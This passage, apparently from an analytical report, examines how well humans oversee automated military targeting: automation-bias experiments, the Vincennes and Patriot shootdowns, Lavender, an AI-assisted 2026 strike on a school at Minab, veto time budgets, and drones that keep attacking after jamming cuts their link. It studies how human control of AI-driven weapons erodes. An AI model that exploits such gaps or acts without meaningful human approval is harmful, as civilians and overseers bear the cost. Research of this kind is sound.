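Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone operation saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. Participants didn't know this, but the robot had told them it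 could be wrong.

In two experiments, people classified targets as "enemy" or "civilian" and could change their answer after hearing a robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory, with 135 participants, and 67 per cent of the time online, with 423. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, and the online result was worse than guessing. A humanlike appearance mattered little, since people reversed 65 per cent of the time even when the machine gave its answers in a plain text box. They were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so they seem to have taken the task fairly seriously.

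The cadets could compare each aircraft in the easier rounds with a guide, but Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory and never learned which answers were right. The researchers note that their task was not meant to resemble real military targeting, and their participants weren't trained operators. Still, it is closer in one respect than the aircraft task to judging the driver's intent at the checkpoint, because the soldier may also never learn whether he was right.

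In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants looked at several people's scan results and said which person was a terrorist. No one who judged without AI advice chose person C. Among participants told that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent chose C, and many explained their choice by saying that artificial intelligence doesn't make mistakes.

### What made people check

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explaining a machine's advice made people rely on it more. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with working it out alone. If the explanation is that a truck's number plate is on a watch list, the soldier can quickly compare the two numbers. If the explanation is that the driver is hostile because he hasn't slowed down, the soldier can confirm that he hasn't slowed down but still doesn't know why.

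Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduced over-reliance in some studies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, but their own participants answered before hearing from the robot, and most still deferred to it. Answering first is therefore probably not enough when people have nothing to check their answer against.

Asking reviewers about parts of the problem and hiding the machine's conclusion may help more. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's top two answers helped them on the 46 questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when participants instead answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. At the checkpoint,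 the software could ask whether the warning sign was lit and whether the soldier had seen this truck before, and only then display "hostile".

Experience with the task also affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts doing the kind of task they did at work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and often wanted to finish quickly. The few studies that found bias among experts doing familiar work found much weaker evidence of it.

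*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, found that people with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations and gained more accuracy from the correct ones than they lost by following the wrong ones they missed. So human review of AI output can work well. Legal reviewers can usually check a recommendation against a written requirement and the papers in the case. Soldiers can check a tank's type in a similar way, but they have no record of what its driver intends to do.

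Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in ten nominations sees mistakes every day and learns what they look like, but if it is wrong once in a thousand, the reviewer may go weeks without seeing one. Better software can still lead to fewer wrong attacks overall, but an army can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

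Working with the software may also change how a person judges. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people sorted images with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the help ended. They also applied its bias to ambiguous images. A reviewer who learned from the software's labels what hostile driving looks like may therefore sincerely agree with it without adding any independent evidence. Armies could reduce this risk by training reviewers on cases with known outcomes before they see the software's labels.

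None of these experiments tested experienced targeting staff under combat conditions. Airport security services test screeners at work by inserting images of fictional weapons into baggage scans and seeing whether the screeners notice them. Armies could similarly insert known errors into the target nominations that reviewers see during exercises. This would directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch at their usual pace and with their usual displays.

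### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also make mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both civilian and military aircraft. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

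A US Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment set to query that spot. The display gave altitude as a number, so crew members had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

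Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner. The Navy's account suggests a different mistake. The system recorded the correct altitude and code, but the crew, believing an attack was under way, misread or misreported them. These errors made the airliner's intent appear hostile, and the human approval that followed was based on them.

The crew of the Vincennes looked for other evidence. They sent radio warnings and got no reply, but the airliner's pilots may not have realised that the warnings were for them, so their silence showed little about their intent. One crewman searched a list of commercial flights and missed this one. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. Useful evidence was therefore available,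 but the captain of the Vincennes did not get a clear account of it before he fired. A display showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than another person to approve the shot.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

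Petrov said in later interviews that he had reasoned partly from what the Americans would be trying to do. A country starting a nuclear war would want to destroy the other side's missiles before they could be launched, so it would fire hundreds of its own, not five. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but by his own account he was still far from certain.

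His argument can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a real first strike had a 1 in 200 chance of beginning with so few missiles, and a sensor fault had a 1 in 2 chance of showing so few. A report of so few missiles would then be 100 times as likely from a fault as from an attack. The same glare could also have caused all five reported launches, so they weren't five independent warnings.

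Ideally, an approving officer would add what Petrov did. He knew something about nuclear strategy that the satellite could not detect, had a few minutes to think, and was willing to contradict the screen. But his job was to pass warnings to commanders, not to approve attacks, and the commanders might have doubted the alarm themselves. If the United States had fired five missiles to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack, the same reasoning would have led him to tell his superiors to ignore a real attack. People remember the case because he was right, so it doesn't show how often officers in his position would be right.

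### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israel's war in Gaza extended the argument about human approval to many more decisions. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, the program looked for people whose behaviour resembled that of known militants, and a sample check had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time, the same error rate as in the example of 1,000 nominations.

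One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target during this period, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 nominations in under six hours. The check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. Sources also said the program sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers and people with the same name as a militant. Most of these people would pass a check that the target was male.

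The Israeli army denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. This would shift responsibility from hurried reviewers to the commanders who decided how much doubt to tolerate, but it wouldn't show how well anyone checked individual targets. The disagreement is about evidence as well as time. A ten-minute review adds little if the analyst only rereads the records that Lavender used,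 while a short call to an informant who knows the man might add a great deal. The army could help settle this by publishing how long reviews took, which sources analysts consulted and how often they rejected a name.

### A thousand targets in a day

Citing US military statements, Defense One (2026) reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. By 28 March the total had passed 11,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), or about 380 a day.

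These rates do not show that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, and they can check fixed sites long before a war. Semafor's sources said the naval compound at Minab, where a missile hit the school, probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If an independent check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work. A large military command could assign 50 people to do that in a ten-hour day.

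Targeting software appeals to armies partly because it lets them use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an American corps that used Maven, the targeting software from the Iran campaign. With it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 nominations among themselves and did nothing else for 12 hours, they would have about 14 minutes for each. CENTCOM has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran or how long they took.

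The software also shapes what reviewers read. Maven ranked targets with the help of Anthropic's Claude model and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A lawyer can check the reasoning in such a draft, but if it describes a school as a naval facility because the database does, the reasoning may be sound and the attack still wrong. The lawyer would need a recent picture or another source to notice the error.

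The most detailed accounts of approval at Minab come from CNN's anonymous sources. Antena 3 CNN's *Culisele atacului american* reports that a target whose record carried a warning about old information needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the strike list. If this account is right, a human approval step existed for this kind of doubt, and the commanders who ignored the warnings had the authority to refuse but chose to act quickly.

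Analysts had too little time to update every record, so they started with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, and left many fixed sites, including the one at Minab, for later. That order made sense for protecting troops, but it put civilians at risk because a building's use can easily change in the ten years after it was recorded. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the school's yard, so a reviewer who looked at recent images would have had good reason to refuse approval.

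A separate process, target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target but is optional under American doctrine. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting before the strike, though a former senior intelligence official called skipping it on the first day of a campaign unthinkable. The Pentagon had also cut the staff most likely to have had independent information about civilians. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the Trump administration in 2025 ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. CENTCOM's own team shrank from ten people to one, though it later refilled a handful of posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

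Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both claims can be true, because a person can make the final decision on a machine's recommendation without learning anything new about the target. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the better question of whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry said it identified rushed targeting, heavy reliance on AI and outdated intelligence among the causes, according to The New Indian Express (*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*).

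CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Such software could give reviewers the independent evidence they lacked at Minab, and could do so for thousands of targets a day. To provide that evidence, it would have to compare each record with recent images, not just with other databases that copied the record.

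## Human supervision with the power to stop an attack

A missile can reach a ship before anyone has approved shooting it down. Navies and armies therefore let some weapons fire without approval, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop them.

At the checkpoint, the software would track the pickup, classify it and match it with the target profile, as it would before asking for approval. It would then sound an alarm, outline the pickup in red and start a countdown while the gun turned towards the road. The gun would fire at the end of the countdown unless the soldier had pressed a stop button. A faster version would have no countdown, so the gun would start firing as the alarm sounded and the soldier could only cut the attack short.

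### When silence counts as consent

If the soldier doesn't press the stop button, he may have checked the truck and agreed with the software. He may also have missed the alarm, be busy with another vehicle, or be unable to tell what the driver wants. The gun fires in all of these cases, and also if he presses the button but the signal is lost. A gun that needed his approval would fire only in the first case.

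Whether that matters depends on how often the alarms are right. Suppose a ship's crew gets 100 alarms, 90 of them for real missiles, and can't decide in time about 40 of them. If those 40 are typical, 36 are missiles and 4 are harmless. Requiring approval would spare the 4 but let 36 missiles through, so most navies would prefer the veto. In the earlier checkpoint example, only 8 per cent of the drivers who set off a single sensor were attackers. Of 40 undecided cases, about 3 would be attackers and 37 would be harmless people, and a gun that fires unless vetoed would fire at all 40.

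The law requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under a veto system, however, the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, even if he is unsure. An army can order supervisors to stop every attack they are unsure about, which formally restores the legal presumption. But a supervisor still has to recognise his doubt and act on it before the countdown ends, and the order doesn't prevent attacks whose alarms he never noticed.

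### The time budget

A veto works only if the stop order arrives in time:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the last point of recall

The last point of recall is the last moment when a stop order can still prevent the harm. For a gun, this is when the bullets leave the barrel. It comes later for a guided missile that the crew can abort in flight or a drone that can pull out of its dive.

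Suppose a ship's gun system detects a missile 4.5 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, and opens fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away. The missile covers the distance between those points in 10 seconds. If the computer takes 3 seconds to classify it and sound the alarm, the supervisor has 7 seconds to intervene. The supervisor of an air-defence battery might have 60 seconds between the alarm and the launch. A loitering drone might signal which vehicle it has selected, wait 10 seconds and then dive for 15. If the dive can be aborted until 3 seconds before impact, the operator has 22 seconds. The table compares these invented figures with the time each supervisor might need, in seconds.

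| Weapon | Notice | Understand | Decide | Transmit | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Air-defence battery | 5 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| Loitering drone | 4 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 22 |
| The same drone, if it first circles for another minute | 4 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 82 |

The gun's supervisor would be 2 seconds too late. If the missile flew twice as fast, he would have only 2 seconds altogether. His useful decision comes earlier, when he either switches the gun to automatic or keeps it off because friendly aircraft are nearby.

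The battery's crew has 10 seconds to spare, so a call to headquarters that took 15 seconds longer than usual would leave them too little time. Real crews may have several minutes or much less. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of 3 to 4 minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile. A crew gets only part of that, because the radar has to detect the missile first and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

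The loitering drone's operator is too late to stop an attack only because of how somebody programmed the drone. If nobody is under attack, the drone can circle for another minute, though this uses some fuel and the target vehicle may get away. The army using the drone can therefore often set its own time limit, whereas the enemy sets the limit for a ship's gun.

After the software has classified the truck and the soldier at the checkpoint has noticed the alarm, he has 6 seconds left, the same as under the approval design. A longer countdown would help if he could use it to call the guard down the road, but much less if he could only keep watching a truck that wasn't slowing down.

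### One person and many weapons

Suppose one operator supervises 12 such drones, each announcing a target every 10 minutes on average. Checking 72 announcements an hour at 25 seconds each takes half an hour. If the announcements come at random, about half of them arrive while the operator is still busy with an earlier one. With 24 drones, the checks would fill the whole hour and the operator would fall further and further behind.

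Announcements also tend to come in groups, because several drones may see the same convoy. Even with the extra minute of circling, the operator can check only three simultaneous announcements in time. The third check ends after 75 seconds and the fourth would end after 100, but the fourth drone can't be recalled after 82. If it needed approval, it would wait, but with a veto it attacks before the operator has finished checking its target. To prevent this, an army has to limit how many drones can announce targets at once.

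### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

For decades, three American systems have let people choose whether the weapon needs their approval to fire or fires unless they veto it. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship at short range, and the U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980. Aegis is the combat system that the cruiser Vincennes carried, and Patriot is the Army's main air and missile defence system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the modes of Aegis and Patriot and find them very similar.

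| Weapon | When a person has to fire | When the weapon fires unless a person stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual mode: the system identifies a threat and recommends firing | Automatic mode: the system chooses a threat and fires, but an operator can override it |
| Aegis | "Auto SM": the system identifies threats and alerts the crew | "Auto-Special": the system fires at anything that meets preset conditions, but a person can halt it |
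| Patriot | Semi-automatic mode: the system identifies and ranks threats | Automatic mode: the system fires at anything that meets preset conditions, but a person can halt it or abort the missile in flight |

Britain also uses Phalanx. Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament says the gun can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticizes the debate over autonomous weapons for often treating them as a future technology, although such systems have long been in service.

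The veto is widely accepted for defence against incoming missiles because a supervisor can learn most of what they need to know from speed and trajectory. A missile has no crew, can't surrender and will hit something unless it is stopped. The supervisor mainly has to confirm that it is a missile, and waiting may kill everyone on the ship. An aircraft is harder to judge, because it may descend towards a battery to attack it or to land at the airfield behind it. Speed and direction show even less about what a truck or a person on foot will do next.

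Patriot's designers built its automatic mode for the easier problem of shooting down missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that its firing logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among many kinds of aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, and his team's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use that mode. But crews used it against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in it despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

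Work (2021) writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that both Patriot and Aegis can quickly return to human control. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence it. These descriptions are compatible because a crew can change modes quickly but, in a missile attack, may not have time to make the decisions it then faces.

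### The British Tornado

Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the object's transponder and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

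The computer classified objects partly by their flight path, and the Tornado's descent met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that coalition aircraft also used, though the Tornado may not have been sending that signal either.

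The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from headquarters. The term does not refer to the automatic firing mode. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

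The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew's training had given it few reasons to doubt the screen.

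CENTCOM's own investigation blamed the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Tornado shootdown may have been a case of failed approval. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The crew would have seen the same symbol, had the same minute to decide and relied on the same training in either automatic or semi-automatic mode.

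### The US Navy F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired, so they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003 the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Hawley, it was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the nonexistent missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

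CENTCOM's summary of its investigation, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes the events differently. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected the jet and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

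The two accounts disagree about whether the radar was tracking a real aircraft or a phantom, and about whether anyone meant to fire. On either account, the agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. The second battery's crew may already have expected a missile because of the first battery's report, and interference may have affected more than one radar. On Hawley's account, the standby rule had also turned the veto into something close to approval, without the person giving it realising.

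CENTCOM decided against disciplinary action, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. He thinks the board judged in hindsight, and he doubts that the crew ever knew it had fired at an F/A-18. An abort option gives supervisors extra seconds to stop an attack, but they have to find out in that time that something is wrong.

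### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board called this a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

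Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but those two attacks were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. As with the drivers at the checkpoint, even rare errors can make up a large share of attacks when nearly everyone the system detects is harmless.

The board found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that batteries could be "very much alone" because the links between Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were weak. It described Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. It recommended giving operators more control.

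*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a later Army study, helps explain why operators had so little control in practice. It reports that tests had shown for years that the system could misclassify aircraft, but training didn't reflect this. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors during Patriot's development.

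After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Better identification would probably have saved the Tornado. Work expects AI to improve identification, and cites an analysis of Afghanistan which found that about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible resulted from misidentification, mostly by people. This is a good argument for more automation in air defence, where the aircraft's identity usually matters most. At the checkpoint, even if software identified the truck perfectly, the soldier would still have to judge what the driver was doing.

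### Supervisors who lose track of the situation

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre during the post-war inquiry, described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He wanted to know how to keep operators alert for that minute.

The operator needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which means noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. At the checkpoint, the soldier would have to notice the truck, realise that it should have slowed down and predict what the driver will do. A supervisor who has been watching a machine do this work may have to go through all three steps from scratch when the alarm sounds.

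Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in the laboratory using an expert system that automated a navigation task and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and those who had kept more control while the system was working lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had gone from working on a problem to watching a machine solve it. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions, which every weapon with a human veto does.

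These were laboratory tasks, but Hawley describes similar problems in Patriot crews. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system and had them practise cases like the two shootdowns. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews moved on before they became proficient. He concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

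He still supports automatic modes against large missile attacks, in which supervisors who interfere too often could let missiles through. Bode and Watts (2021) are more critical. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, they argue that decades of using such weapons have gradually reduced meaningful human control in some situations. If they are right, the long service of these weapons is a poor argument for using the same design against people on the ground.

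A stop order can also fail to get from one person to another. On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser in the Red Sea, mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down as the jet came in to land on a carrier. Both crew members ejected. The ship then fired at a second F/A-18, about a minute behind the first, and missed, with the missile passing one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

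The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found people on the ship had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft wasn't working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The captain had lost situational awareness, and his team couldn't help him regain it.

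The captain decided to fire, so this was not a failure of the automatic mode. But anyone trying to stop the attack had the same limited time. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the carrier group's staff first realised that something was seriously wrong when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed enemy missile. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the ship from firing at the second jet. Noticing the mistake was of little use unless somebody with authority acted on it and the people firing heard the order.

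### When jamming cuts the link

A person who must approve an attack needs a working link to the weapon until they have approved it, but a supervisor with a veto needs one until the weapon can no longer be recalled. If jamming cuts the link before then, the supervisor cannot stop the weapon, and its programming determines what happens next.

A drone that loses contact with its operator can abort the attack by flying home or crashing somewhere harmless. This protects bystanders best, but it lets an enemy with a jammer prevent every attack. The drone can instead circle while it tries to reconnect. That keeps the decision with a person, but the drone may run out of fuel, and what the operator last saw goes out of date. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 10 minutes, with different people on board. The drone can also continue the attack, which makes jamming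 less useful to the enemy but leaves nobody able to stop the attack if a child runs into the road.

Continuing an attack after a drone loses its link to its operator is easier to defend if a person has already chosen the target and the drone is seconds from hitting it. The drone then resembles an ordinary fire-and-forget missile. If it goes on to search for a new target, it is operating without human control. The American directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves after losing contact.

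Designers can also combine these responses. A drone might continue its attack for 5 seconds after losing contact and then break off, or it might continue against a tank but abort against a person. The second rule requires software that can distinguish tanks from people, which is much easier than recognizing whether a person wants to surrender.

LOCAAS was a small flying US weapon that could search about 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and attack any that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders feared that it would hit the wrong targets, especially in larger search areas or on longer missions. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would also have raised the weapon's cost and given the enemy something to attack. Partly for these reasons, LOCAAS never entered service.

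Some developers in Ukraine have made the opposite choice. According to a developer, who has an interest in showing that such drones work, the ten drones mentioned earlier went on to attack Russian soldiers after losing their link in 2026. The account doesn't establish how well the drones would distinguish soldiers from civilians or recognise a surrender. The attacks may well have been lawful, since soldiers are generally lawful targets, but no supervisor could have called off a drone if a soldier had raised his hands to surrender.

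Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Jamming removes direct control, so the operators of those ten drones could then rely only on earlier testing and whatever limits they had set before launch.

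## Limits set before launch and rules for doubtful cases

Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, the only human decisions still in force are those made before launch. People can use those decisions to keep a weapon out of situations that require judging intent, which its sensors can't detect. For example, if an army lets a checkpoint gun fire by itself at incoming rockets but never at road traffic, nobody has to build software that judges drivers' intent. Soldiers still have to decide what to do about an approaching pickup.

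### Restricting the task

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of control. People can restrict what the weapon attacks, where and for how long. They can change its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise it and step in, which is the only kind that needs a working communications link during the attack.

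Restricting the type of target does the most to avoid questions of intent. A drone that attacks only a particular model of air-defence radar has to recognise the radar, and its operators' intent hardly matters, whereas attacking "suspicious vehicles" requires a judgement about intent on every flight.

Limits on area and time reduce how many things the weapon encounters. Suppose a drone that hunts tanks mistakes a combine harvester for a tank about once for every 100 square kilometres it watches for an hour. If it searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the chance of at least one mistake is about 5 per cent. If it searches 100 square kilometres for five hours, it will make about five mistakes. Pentagon leaders' doubts about the LOCAAS munition also grew with the search area and the length of the mission.

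A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage but doesn't make any single attack more likely to be right. If the larger area contains two tanks and five harvesters that a drone with one warhead would mistake for tanks, the drone will probably attack a harvester.

Keeping civilians away is easiest at sea or around a fenced base. Most autonomous weapons now in use operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, according to the ICRC, and many are fixed in place. In a town, an army can tell people to leave, but some will be too old, too ill or too frightened to go. Civilians who stay keep their legal protection, so the army can't assume that anyone still there is an enemy.

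At the checkpoint, engineers could add speed humps that held traffic to 20 kilometres an hour, so that the last 300 metres took 54 seconds to drive instead of 18. They could also lay a lane of deep gravel, like those on steep hills for trucks whose brakes have failed. The gravel could stop a vehicle well short of the barrier, and the soldiers wouldn't need to know until afterwards whether it was a runaway truck or a bomber.

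The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN expert group, included many of these limits. Under the draft, states would restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. The draft also called for a "defined perimeter", but it gave no figures for any of these limits, so the perimeter could be as small as a runway or as large as a province.

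### What else fits the profile

A gunner aims an ordinary shell at a particular place and time, but an autonomous weapon attacks wherever and whenever its sensors find something that matches its target profile. Article 36 uses this distinction to explain why the profile matters so much, and gives landmines as an example. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off under more than 10 kilograms of pressure and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. The second profile is narrower because fewer things weigh that much. But a child can set off the first mine and a farmer's tractor the second, because neither mine can detect which side anyone is on.

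The things that match a target profile are almost never exactly the things its designer had in mind. Narrowing the profile spares more bystanders, but the weapon then misses more real targets, such as a tank under a layer of branches. A crude profile can still be safe in the right place. A weapon that attacks any hot engine would be dangerous on a road that civilians share with an army, but much less so in a desert area that only the army uses. A commander therefore has to know everything the profile will match, including unintended targets.

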